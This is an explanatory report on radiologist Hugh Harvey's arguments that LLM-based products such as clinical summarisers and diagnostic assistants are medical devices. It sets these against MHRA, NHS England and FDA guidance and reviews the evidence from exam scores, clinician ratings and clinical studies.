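# Hugh Harvey on regulating general-purpose language models in healthcare

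## Who Hugh Harvey is and how medical device rules work

Hugh Harvey is a British radiologist who runs Hardian Health, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved. Much of his argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts by predicting likely next words. He argues that an LLM is a medical device whenever its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and must then meet the same rules as any other device. He also argues that those rules make safe innovation possible.

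The best-known LLMs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose models, which their developers offer for any task without stating a medical use. This makes them hard to regulate as medical devices, because device law applies to products with a stated use, and almost all of the maker's later duties depend on that use.

### Career and commercial interest

Hardian Health's *Meet Our Experienced Multidisciplinary Team* lists Harvey as managing director and a former consultant radiologist. Harvey (2020) wrote in *The Story of Radiology AI*, a short introduction to a podcast interview, that he had earlier been a consultant at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Trust in London, taken a research degree on computer analysis of prostate MRI scans, led regulatory affairs at the digital health company Babylon, and then become clinical director of Kheiron Medical, a company developing breast screening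 software. An older biography, The King's Fund's *Hugh Harvey*, also mentions the research degree and a year at Babylon, but puts Babylon before a consultant post in academic radiology at King's College London.

At Kheiron, Harvey saw device approval from the maker's side. The company's software, Mia, analyses mammograms using deep learning, a method in which layered neural networks learn from examples. The Times' *AI is Transforming How Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer* dates Mia's CE mark, the EU's mark of conformity, to July 2018. Kheiron's announcement quoted Harvey as clinical director and cited a retrospective study in which Mia beat recognised accuracy standards for a single radiologist. Further clinical evaluations were just starting at the time.

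According to NHS England's *Mia mammography intelligent assessment*, Mia was the first product from a UK company to receive a CE mark for deep learning software in radiology. In Hardian Health's *How to get ChatGPT regulatory approved as a medical device*, Harvey and Mike Pogose, Hardian's director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs, call it the first approved AI-driven device to reach the market. The NHS and Times accounts support only the narrower claim. HDR UK's *Dr Hugh Harvey*, a biography from the national health data institute, credits him with helping to CE mark over 30 devices.

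Hardian Health drafts intended use statements, plans regulatory strategy, builds quality systems and guides clients through certification. It stands to get more work when more products need approval, so Harvey's reading of the law is worth checking against the regulators' documents.

### Regulation as an enabler

In Hardian Health's *High hopes and hard truths about AI in healthcare*, Harvey disputed the claim that regulations stifle innovation, writing that "they are an enabler to safe and effective innovation". He reasoned that LLMs produce false statements that could degrade the patient record if nobody catches them, and that trust in such tools depends on rules that keep pace with them.

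About two years later, Harvey gave the example of Sanome, a UK company whose software helps clinicians predict hospital-acquired infections in neurological patients. Hardian Health's *From AI regulation to NHS adoption* (2026), his account of Hardian's April 2026 conference, describes how Sanome's staff told the audience that they had spent a long time trying to avoid the hard route before taking it. The product now has a CE mark. Harvey concluded that regulation is a core part of building a product that can reach patients.

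One company's success shows that it is possible to get through the regulatory process, but not how many companies gave up or how many useful products arrived late. Harvey and Pogose themselves estimated in 2023 that an LLM-based diagnostic product would take millions in capital and several years, and wondered whether the technology might be redundant by the end. The claim is more convincing about which products deserve to reach patients than about speed. Even Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK device regulator, has called for a "more proportionate barrier" to market entry for AI devices, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs.

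### Where he has made the case

Harvey has set out his views on LLMs in articles on his company's website, some written with Pogose, and in a 2023 journal commentary with four co-authors. He has also discussed them in podcasts and talks. BMJ Future Health's *Hugh Harvey* and the Hamlyn Symposium's *Dr Hugh Harvey* are speaker profiles.

Many of the company articles are undated, and a year makes a difference in this field. The article on getting ChatGPT approved is from 2023, since Harvey and Pogose mention that year's economic climate and a consultation then open at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. *High hopes and hard truths* is probably from mid-2024, judging by the studies Harvey cites and its place on the site next to a post about the HLTH Europe conference. His remark there that nobody had yet won approval for an LLM applies to that time.

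### The approval sequence

Harvey and Pogose set out the device rules step by step in the 2023 article, using an imagined diagnostic assistant called MedGPT. *UKCA marking requirements for medical devices*, the official NHS guidance, has the same outline, in which developers work out the risk class, read the legislation for that class, generate evidence and documentation, and prove that they have met the requirements.

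The maker first writes down the product's intended purpose, which US law calls "intended use". This is the use stated in the product's labelling, instructions and promotion. A full statement covers who will use the product, on which patients, for which conditions and in what setting. Harvey and Pogose add reasonably foreseeable misuse.

A product's intended purpose decides whether it qualifies as a medical device. MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* summarises the definition in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which govern devices in Great Britain, as an instrument, apparatus, material or other article intended for use on human beings for a medical purpose. That purpose can be diagnosing, preventing or treating disease or injury, replacing or modifying part of the anatomy or a physiological process, or controlling conception. Software can qualify on the same terms.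 MHRA said in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that LLMs directed only at general purposes, with no medical claims from their developers, are unlikely to be devices, while those developed for or directed toward medical purposes are likely to be.

A product that qualifies then needs a risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest), which determines how much outside checking it needs. For software, EU guidance bases the class on how much the output influences a patient's care and how serious the patient's condition is. Harvey and Pogose reproduce the grid that combines these two factors.

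| What the software does | Critical risk for patient | Serious risk | Non-serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | III | IIb | IIa |
| Drives clinical management | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Informs clinical management | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A few words in the intended purpose can therefore move a product up a class. Harvey and Pogose place software that only informs a doctor's decision in class IIa, and warn that a claim to diagnose or treat could easily move it to IIb or III. They apply the grid to both the UK and the EU, which is too simple. According to the MHRA's *Regulating medical devices in the UK*, the rules in Great Britain still derive from older EU directives, and the EU regulation that replaced those directives moved some class I devices into higher classes. The same product can therefore be in a lower class in Great Britain than in the EU.

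The manufacturer, the company legally responsible for a device placed on the market under its name, also needs a quality management system. This is a set of documented procedures for designing the product, controlling risks, handling complaints and managing changes. The usual standard for it is ISO 13485. A second standard, ISO 14971, covers risk. Hardian Health's *Insights* outlines the method, which is to identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, put controls in place, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the clinical benefit.

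The manufacturer provides technical and clinical evidence. For the technical evidence, it verifies and validates the software under IEC 62304, the software life cycle standard, and shows that the software is secure and handles personal data lawfully. For the clinical evidence, it reviews the published literature and, if that is not enough, runs a clinical investigation with ethical approval. All the clinical evidence goes into a clinical evaluation report, which has to support each claim in the intended purpose.

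Who checks this work depends on the class. Makers of class I devices declare conformity themselves, unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function, in which case they must also bring in an outside body. In the higher classes, an independent organisation audits the quality system and reviews the technical file. Harvey and Pogose told readers to expect fees in the tens of thousands and a wait of months to years before an audit could start. Some auditors have since changed how they charge. At the 2026 conference one, Scarlet, described a subscription for software-only devices that lets makers ship regular updates without paying for each submission.

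After a successful audit the manufacturer can apply the mark, register the device and sell it with its label and instructions. For as long as the device is on sale, the manufacturer has a legal duty to carry out post-market surveillance, which means monitoring safety and performance in use by collecting complaints and reports of harm and actively looking for problems. MHRA's *New leadership and a focus on software* (2025) announced new surveillance regulations for June 2025, and an MHRA speaker at Hardian's 2026 conference described the stricter monitoring they introduced. A manufacturer that neglects surveillance can lose the right to sell the device.

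### UKCA, CE and FDA

The UKCA mark shows that a device meets the rules for Great Britain. If the device's class requires an outside audit, a UK approved body carries it out. The UKCA mark is not valid in the EU or Northern Ireland, where the EU's device regulation applies and devices need a CE mark. An EU notified body must carry out any outside audit for the CE mark. Each body is separate from the regulator that designates and supervises it.

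A CE mark also lets a company sell a device in Britain, so one audit is often enough. That arrangement was due to end no later than 30 June 2030. On 21 October 2026 the government confirmed that it would recognise CE marks indefinitely, and InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices* reported that manufacturers would not need both approvals after 2030. In November, however, the Swiss export agency Switzerland Global Enterprise (2026) noted that the old deadlines still legally applied.

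In the United States, the FDA reviews devices directly. A maker can use the 510(k) route if its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A product with no such predecessor may need a De Novo submission, which Harvey and Pogose warned takes longer and involves closer scrutiny. They thought an LLM-based device might well need one. Some low-risk devices are exempt from 510(k) review.

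### Why general-purpose models fit the sequence badly

Each stage depends on the maker being able to describe the product, test it and keep it stable. A general-purpose LLM has no single stated use, so the first document in the sequence is hard to write and the risk class has no firm basis. A maker can narrow the stated use on paper, but the model may still answer questions outside it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from the agency's programme for exploring regulatory problems with real AI products, says that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output, especially without guardrails.

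LLMs are also non-deterministic, so they can give different outputs for the same input, and a test result may not predict the next answer. The MHRA workshop behind the Airlock report listed non-determinism among the risks, along with hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and the difficulty of explaining how a model reached an answer.

Building a medical product on another company's model is harder when that company doesn't disclose how it trained the model. Harvey and Pogose pointed out in 2023 that the developers of ChatGPT had not published how they built, trained or maintained it. Device makers call such a component "software of unknown provenance" because they cannot inspect its development records.

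Approval covers the device that the manufacturer tested, but the developer of an underlying model may change that model without warning or withdraw it. The Airlock report adds that frequent updates, including those prompted by surveillance, make it harder to track a device's current safety and performance.

Regulators in the US and Britain are reconsidering parts of the sequence. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). In Britain, a National Commission had advised the MHRA on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications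 for a third Airlock phase, on surveillance and on managing AI devices throughout their life.

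## When a general-purpose model becomes a medical device

Harvey and the regulators agree that a general-purpose model becomes a medical device once its maker gives it a medical purpose, but they have disagreed about what counts as doing so. They have argued mostly about software that drafts clinical notes, because it does medical paperwork without openly claiming to diagnose anyone.

### Two positions from 2023

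Under the distinction the MHRA drew in March 2023, a general model can become a medical device if a company adapts it for a specifically medical purpose or if its developer claims that it is suitable for one. The agency accepted that companies might struggle to produce the required documentation for an LLM, but said that this did not exempt them. On this view, a person who asks an ordinary chatbot about chest pain does not turn it into a device, because its status depends on what the developer does.

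In June 2023 Harvey and four co-authors (Stephen Gilbert, Tom Melvin, Erik Vollebregt and Paul Wicks) published "Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices", a commentary in *Nature Medicine*. Gilbert, the lead author, is a professor of medical device regulatory science at TU Dresden. According to the university's press release *Dangerous chatbots* (2023), almost every medical use of an LLM requires regulatory control in the EU and the US, because LLMs often produce convincing statements that are wrong and nobody can be certain of the evidence behind an answer.

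It is unclear how far this goes beyond the MHRA's view. If "medical use" means products sold for medicine, the two positions are close. If the term includes members of the public putting medical questions to a general chatbot, the commentary is much broader. According to a summary on the website of DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, the commentary argues that LLMs become devices when they "enter the realm of medical decision making", which fits either reading. Its advice to developers fits the narrower one, because it is meant for a company that has already decided to make a medical product. It recommends stating a specific intended purpose, matching development to the risk class, constraining prompts and responses, and running a quality management programme.

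Harvey discussed the harder case of general-purpose models in *LLMs as medical devices with Dr Hugh Harvey*, an episode of the Royal Society of Medicine's RSM Digital Health podcast. The episode's listing includes the question of whether users should be allowed to ask these models medical questions, but does not give his answer.

### The argument about summarisers

Ambient scribes, which UK regulators call ambient voice technology, are software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In Hardian Health's *Are LLM-based ambient scribes and clinical summarisers medical devices?*, Harvey and Pogose argued that scribes built on LLMs are medical devices, and so are tools that draft discharge summaries from a patient's record or condense a radiologist's dictated findings. The article is undated but predates NHS England's April 2025 guidance on the subject.

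Clinicians use clinical notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports to share information for diagnosis and treatment, and mistakes in them can harm patients. Harvey and Pogose wrote that only accredited professionals may produce these documents. Software that drafts them therefore automates part of a regulated activity, so they thought it reasonable to regulate the software too.

Harvey and Pogose next looked at what the software does to the information. The MHRA's general guidance on software cites an EU document, MEDDEV 2.1/6, which excludes software that only stores, archives or communicates data, compresses it without loss, or performs a "simple search", which retrieves records by matching their metadata. A summariser does more than this because it keeps some statements, drops others and generates new text, and nobody can reconstruct the full consultation from the result. They called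 this a type of lossy compression.

They also cited an EU example about hospital monitoring software. The software raised no alarms, but it filtered alarms from bedside devices according to users' rules and could delay them. EU regulators treated the filter as a device function because the delay created new information about the patient. Harvey and Pogose likened this to a summariser, which filters medical information according to instructions in a prompt.

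Harvey and Pogose rejected the usual defence of these products, that a clinician reviews every draft. They argued that AI tools in radiology and pathology also produce results for a person to sign off, and are still devices. They added that a summariser saves time only if the clinician does not reread the whole record or replay the consultation. Under the MHRA's software guidance, a program may be a device if it interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data.

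Harvey and Pogose are right that sign-off doesn't exempt a product, but the product still needs a medical purpose to be a device. Even then, the EU guidance says only that software which alters medical information for a medical purpose "could be" one. Their argument therefore depends on its first step, which infers the software's purpose from the document's. Doctors also write discharge letters in word processors, which are not devices, and Harvey and Pogose mention people who class summarisers as "utility software" like Microsoft Word. A summariser can leave out a symptom that the patient mentioned, which a word processor does not do. That is a good reason to think summarisers are riskier, but it doesn't settle whether their purpose is medical.

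They did not claim the risk was high. They accepted there was a case for class I in the UK and expected class II in the EU. Under class I, the maker of a summariser in Britain would have had a device manufacturer's duties, but usually no outside audit.

### The FDA's four criteria

For the United States, Harvey and Pogose relied on an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria in FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Harvey and Pogose had applied the same four criteria to summarisers and found that summarisers met only one.

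| To be exempt, the software must | Met? | Harvey and Pogose's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | No | Such data can come up in the consultation or appear in the record |
| Display, analyse or print medical information | Yes | Summaries display information about the patient |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | No | Summarisers only summarise |
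| Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations | No | The professional is not expected to check all the source information every time |

They reported that the FDA had confirmed this when Hardian asked how it would classify such products. They concluded that summarisers must be considered medical devices in the US.

The four criteria alone do not support that conclusion. A product needs an exemption only if it would otherwise be a device, and US law defines a device as a product intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA explains, under the first criterion, that software that analyses images or signals remains a device if it also has one of these purposes. Software that analyses images of the retina to control entry to a building, for example, fails the first criterion but is not a device, because it has no medical purpose.

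The third criterion shows the difficulty most clearly. Harvey and Pogose judged that summarisers failed it because they make no recommendations. A program that prints appointment letters would fail for the same reason. If failing the criterion were enough to make software a device, a program could become one by no longer making recommendations.

Decision support is also only one of several exclusions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists four others: administrative support for a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle without a link to disease, electronic patient records, and transferring, storing or displaying data. A scribe maker might try to use the administrative or records exclusion, although each has its own conditions. Harvey and Pogose could still be right about the result, but they would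 have to show that a summariser has a medical purpose, as their British argument also requires.

The FDA's 2026 guidance also weakens two of their three negative answers. The FDA treats a written radiology report, an annotated heart trace or a laboratory result in the record as medical information, which belongs under the second criterion and does not fail the first. It also lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the outputs that meet the third criterion.

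The fourth criterion is still an obstacle. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language how they developed and validated the software, and that the output include the patient-specific information a professional needs to check it. A doctor can check a scribe's note against their memory of the consultation they have just held, but to check a summary of ten years of records, they have to open the records.

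Ankeet Tanna, a clinical consultant at Hardian Health, wrote in the company's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that generating discharge papers would now count as a non-device function. The FDA requires such software to meet the other criteria too, including the fourth. Tanna also pointed to a new radiology example. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a single diagnostic recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The rules apply in full to software that analyses the image itself.

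### NHS England and the MHRA on scribes

British guidance was at first in line with Harvey's view. In April 2025 NHS England published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025). According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), the guidance described products that only transcribe as "likely not medical devices", while those that use generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify" and would need registration with the MHRA. NHS England was firmer in June. SSLMCs, which represents local medical committees, reported a notification that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least class I status.

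The law firm Burges Salmon noted that this matched earlier MHRA guidance on digital mental health technology, under which software that puts a summary into a patient's record would be a device. Harvey and Pogose had cited the same guidance. Another law firm, Bristows, later blamed the confusion on that guidance, published in February 2025, which its *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* describes as ambiguously written.

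On 29 July 2026 the MHRA took a different position. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. The same applies to software that drafts letters and discharge summaries, or that suggests clinical codes for conditions the speakers explicitly named.

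The MHRA illustrated the rule with nine examples. In example 2, a scribe summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient, and the clinician checks the summary before it enters the record. The maker presents the product as administrative help, so it is not a device. The software in example 7 has the same function, but it is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A company could therefore move its product out of device regulation by changing its sales material.

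The MHRA based this on the legal definition of intended purpose, which depends on the maker's own claims. It reasoned that neither use in a clinic nor the clinical value of its output makes a product a device. Its comparison was software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help them decide on treatment, but documenting the meeting is not in itself a medical purpose. This reasoning contradicts the first step in Harvey and Pogose's argument.

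The MHRA does not, however, accept a general disclaimer if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in sales presentations. In example 6, a scribe that its maker describes as administrative is a device because it has an "insights" button that suggests diagnoses and treatments, even with a warning attached. A product that analyses test results and suggests diagnoses for a report is also a device, as is one that orders follow-up tests without asking a clinician. A device whose output is decisive for a diagnosis belongs in class IIa.

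LLMs complicate this because a summariser may insert a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The MHRA said that unintended outputs and misuse do not by themselves create a new intended purpose, though it expects makers to design products that keep to their stated purpose. Its guidance does not cover how to handle products that are not devices. Makers of devices are legally required to carry out post-market surveillance, but the maker of an exempt scribe has no such duty to look for these errors.

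The Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors, objected and called scribes "inference machines", because they identify and prioritise information, which involves judging what is important enough to include. The college argued that when a summary informs diagnosis or treatment, it is hard to deny that the software is supporting decisions. It also warned that similar products could face different rules because they were marketed differently. Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital health lead, thought failures under light regulation could lead to more restrictive intervention later.

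The college's point about marketing is correct, as examples 2 and 7 show. But the dependence on claims comes from the 2002 regulations, not the MHRA, and Harvey treats the maker's stated purpose as the start of the approval process. His case for regulating summarisers, like the college's, relies much more on what the software does. Parliament might have to change the definition of a medical device to regulate every summariser on that ground, since new guidance can only interpret the definition.

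The heads of technology at NHS England and of the MHRA wrote to NHS trusts on the same day. In the letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), they said the guidance reflected the National Commission's recommendation for a clear approach in proportion to risk. They told trusts to review any change in a product's functions that might alter its regulatory status, and to secure contractual rights to manage such changes. Hospitals are therefore responsible for some of the work of noticing when a scribe has become a medical device.

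In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the technology trade body techUK welcomed the clarity of the guidance, while BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reported dismay among doctors and patient advocates. A month after the guidance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. England's health safety investigators have since opened an inquiry into the risks and, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation*, expect to publish findings in summer 2027.

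Harvey does not appear to have responded publicly to the July guidance. His article with Pogose still carries a note that NHS England had confirmed summarisation as a device function, which is no longer the position in Great Britain.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI raised the question again for general-purpose models in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and wellness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At launch it was not available to users in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

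If OpenAI offered the same product in Britain, the MHRA would consider the rest of the company's material as well as the disclaimer. OpenAI's launch post includes "How's my cholesterol trending?" as a sample question, which a regulator could see as monitoring disease. OpenAI also writes that physicians' feedback shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, and a regulator could see that urgency as a judgement about how serious a patient's condition is. OpenAI could reply that it is explaining the results of tests a doctor has already ordered. The case for calling this product a device is stronger than for ordinary ChatGPT, because OpenAI has adapted and promoted it for health. The MHRA is also stricter about products for the public. For lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one, which would put the product in class IIa.

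In the US, OpenAI cannot rely on the decision-support exemption for ChatGPT Health, because the exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA says that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under its other policies, including the one on low-risk wellness products, the agency may still choose not to enforce the rules. Otherwise, OpenAI has to show that ChatGPT Health has no medical purpose.

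Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that ChatGPT Health has a medical intended use. They point out that the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it, as well as from promotional claims. They reason that people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid a doctor's visit, and that if OpenAI has not built in guardrails to prevent this, the omission is part of the design.

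A developer's knowledge of actual use may be too broad a test, though. OpenAI says that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If knowing this were enough to make a product a medical device, ordinary ChatGPT would be one too, and the MHRA's 2023 distinction between general and medical models would have little effect. The argument from the product's design is more convincing, since OpenAI built this version to work with patients' own records.

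Harvey does not appear to have published a view on ChatGPT Health. His account of Hardian's April 2026 conference mentions a talk on the FDA's new guidance but not ChatGPT Health. Tanna thought the status of a related product, OpenEvidence, was unclear. It answers medical questions for clinicians. A user can describe a particular patient, and the model may answer with a single diagnosis.

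## What evidence Harvey asks for and what exam scores show

Medical device makers have to show that their products are safe and work as intended. LLMs first attracted attention in medicine for their scores on exam questions, but Harvey does not appear to have commented publicly on those scores. His 2023 article with Pogose for Hardian Health mentions Med-PaLM, Google's medical model, only as an example of a model that might one day come with the documentation device makers need. It describes in detail the evidence Harvey and Pogose would want instead of exam scores.

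### The exam results

ChatGPT scored between 52.4% and 75% across the three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, according to Science Media Centre's *AI that can (almost) pass a medical licensing exam*. The pass mark is about 60%.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested Google's models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of that exam. Each question describes a patient. Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model tuned to follow instructions, got 67.6% right with four options, over 17 points better than the previous best, and 62.0% with five. Google Research's summary page, *Med-PaLM*, credits the 67.6% to the medical model of that name, but in the paper it is Flan-PaLM's score.

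Med-PaLM 2 raised the score to 86.5% within months. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* that this figure came from a variant tuned only on MedQA. The version they built to also answer the public's questions scored 85.4%. It wrote 11 reasoned answers to each exam question, used them to produce 33 refined answers, and chose the most common one. Without this method, and with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 79.7%. A doctor who asks a question once would get a single answer, not one chosen by this vote.

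The same paper lists 86.1% for a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not adapted to medicine, so a high score did not require a medical model. The newest models routinely exceed 90%, according to Peter Attia's *Clinical performance of AI models*, and the tests no longer distinguish between them.

These questions test medical knowledge and the ability to apply it to a case that an expert has already written up, with the relevant findings in the text and the right answer among the options. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that this is easier than clinical work, where a doctor must get the information from the patient and turn it into a plan. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models fall short in clinical conversations* describes a test of four models by researchers at Harvard and Stanford. All four did well on exam-style questions but had trouble asking simulated patients for relevant history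 and combining scattered information. Exam scores also count every wrong answer equally, whether the mistake would be harmless or fatal.

### Clinicians' ratings of longer answers

Google's researchers also asked clinicians to rate longer answers to questions from the public. In the first study, nine clinicians judged answers to 140 questions without knowing the source of the answers, and each answer had one rater.

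| Clinicians' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Flan-PaLM had passed the exam test, but the raters thought nearly a third of its answers could lead to harm. Med-PaLM was the same model with further tuning on a few medical examples. It came close to the clinicians on consensus and harm, but far more of its answers than theirs contained something wrong or inappropriate. Singhal and colleagues suggested that its more detailed answers left out less but gave more room for error. They also called the harm ratings subjective estimates, because they had not based the work on a specific intended use.

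Physicians compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to 1,066 questions with answers written by physicians. They preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures, and judged that the model better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. The physician-written answers did better on the ninth measure, inaccurate or irrelevant content. Singhal and colleagues cautioned that length may have helped the model. On the smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer length was 794 characters for the model and 337.5 for the physicians. The physicians who wrote answers had also written for a general reader, with no particular patient or clinical setting in mind.

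These ratings are more informative than the exam scores because they cover omissions and possible harm. But they are still opinions about text, and no patient acted on the answers.

### MedGPT as a testable product

Harvey and Pogose began by defining the intended use of an imagined product, MedGPT, which suggests three possible diagnoses to a qualified doctor during an outpatient consultation. It draws on the doctor's prompts, a transcript of the consultation, the patient's record and a curated database of medical knowledge. The intended use covers only patients over 18 whose condition is not immediately life-threatening, and it excludes emergency care, paediatrics, obstetrics and psychiatry. The doctor may use the suggestions to inform a decision but may not rely on them for a formal diagnosis, so Harvey and Pogose expected the product to fall into class IIa.

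Each of these limits lets evaluators answer a question that nobody can answer about a general-purpose model. Because only doctors may use MedGPT, a study can recruit doctors and test the prompts they write. The public may get very different results. In a study discussed on the podcast *Code & Cure*, laypeople acted out medical conditions and asked LLMs for advice. Small changes in wording switched the advice from resting at home to going to the emergency department.

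The limits on patients determine whom to enrol. They can also be tested. Harvey and Pogose proposed a module of fixed rules that would block questions about excluded groups, so a tester could submit several hundred questions about pregnant patients and count how many get through. Because the list is limited to three diagnoses, researchers can score whether it includes the right one.

Some of the limits are hard to apply. A doctor may not know that a condition is immediately life-threatening until after the diagnosis, so an outpatient with chest tightness could fall inside or outside the limits. Adult outpatient medicine is also still a huge field. A list of three suggestions can include the right answer while the other two lead to needless tests, so a study would have to measure needless testing too.

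The knowledge database needs its own validation. MedGPT would check the LLM's answers against it and send back any that failed, which works only if the database is accurate. Harvey and Pogose pointed out that papers can be biased or outdated, and that guidelines, populations and disease rates differ between countries. They expected a maker to repeat the clinical investigation in each country where it wanted to sell.

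They thought the largest hurdle was probably the clinical investigation, which they called "the mother of clinical investigations". It would compare MedGPT's suggestions with doctors' and aim to show non-inferiority, meaning that the software is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. An independent panel would approve the test cases, and experts would agree on which answers were acceptable. The study would need special checks for "red flag" cases and enough patients to examine subgroups. Ideally, nobody would change the software during the study.

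Suppose MedGPT and doctors each list the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and the agreed margin is five percentage points. If each is tested on a separate group of cases, the study needs about 1,000 cases per group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at the usual significance level. Showing it separately for patients over 75, or for skin conditions, would take about 1,000 cases of that kind per group.

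MedGPT is supposed to assist doctors, but the design's main comparison is between the software and doctors working without it. Software that performs as well as doctors on its own could still make doctors perform worse, for instance by leading them to abandon a correct diagnosis. Comparing doctors with and without MedGPT would test the stated use directly. Harvey and Pogose required that comparison only if the maker claimed that the software saved doctors time.

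The standard is otherwise reasonable for this kind of product, and it agrees with the 2023 commentary Harvey co-wrote. In TU Dresden's press release on the commentary, Gilbert said developers of medical chatbots must demonstrate safety and clinical efficacy. Neither exam scores nor ratings of written answers would meet that requirement.

### The two studies Harvey cited

In *High hopes and hard truths*, his later article for Hardian Health, Harvey used two studies to argue that the evidence did not yet justify the enthusiasm. The first was *Comparative Evaluation of LLMs in Clinical Oncology*, by Rydzewski and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. They asked five models 2,044 oncology questions, three times each, and had the models rate their own confidence from 1 to 4.

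GPT-4 was the only model to score above the 50th percentile of human results from 2013 and 2014. The models did worse on clinical oncology than on background subjects such as statistics and cancer biology, and worse on cancers that mainly affect women. The researchers combined repeated prompts with the models' confidence ratings to pick out groups of questions on which GPT-4 was right 81.1% of the time and Claude-v1 81.7%. Every model still had a clinically significant error rate, and the errors included some repeated consistently and some made with high confidence.

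Harvey reported this accurately, but the study also relied on exam questions, which came from an in-training examination for radiation oncologists, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The results are good evidence that models differ and make serious mistakes, but they cannot show how often a doctor using GPT-4 would harm a patient. The models tested are also old. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, a more recent comparison of five models including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found median accuracy scores of 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 on one rare thyroid cancer, though performance still varied substantially between models.

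In the second study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) examined 10,679 replies to patients' messages from primary care doctors at UC San Diego Health. The health system's Epic records software drafted replies for some of the doctors. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and used 70 other doctors without the drafts as a further comparison.

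The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time doctors spent answering messages. Reading time instead rose by 21.8%, probably because doctors had to read the draft as well as the message. In the group that started immediately, median reading time rose only from 26 to 31 seconds per message. Time spent writing did not change significantly, and replies were 17.9% longer. Some doctors still liked the drafts for their empathetic tone.

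Harvey described the longer reading time correctly. He also wrote that some drafts posed severe risks if doctors did not edit them properly, but Tai-Seale and colleagues reported no such finding. He may have been thinking of a different study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which the hospital group Mass General Brigham ran and described in a press release. GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question, and drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts could put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and that 0.6% could risk death. The risky drafts usually failed to tell the patient to seek urgent care.

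Later research on draft replies has had mixed results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, few doctors used the drafts, nearly all who did had to edit them, and time savings were inconsistent. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a hospital used the draft for 58% of messages, but spent longer reading and saved no significant time overall.

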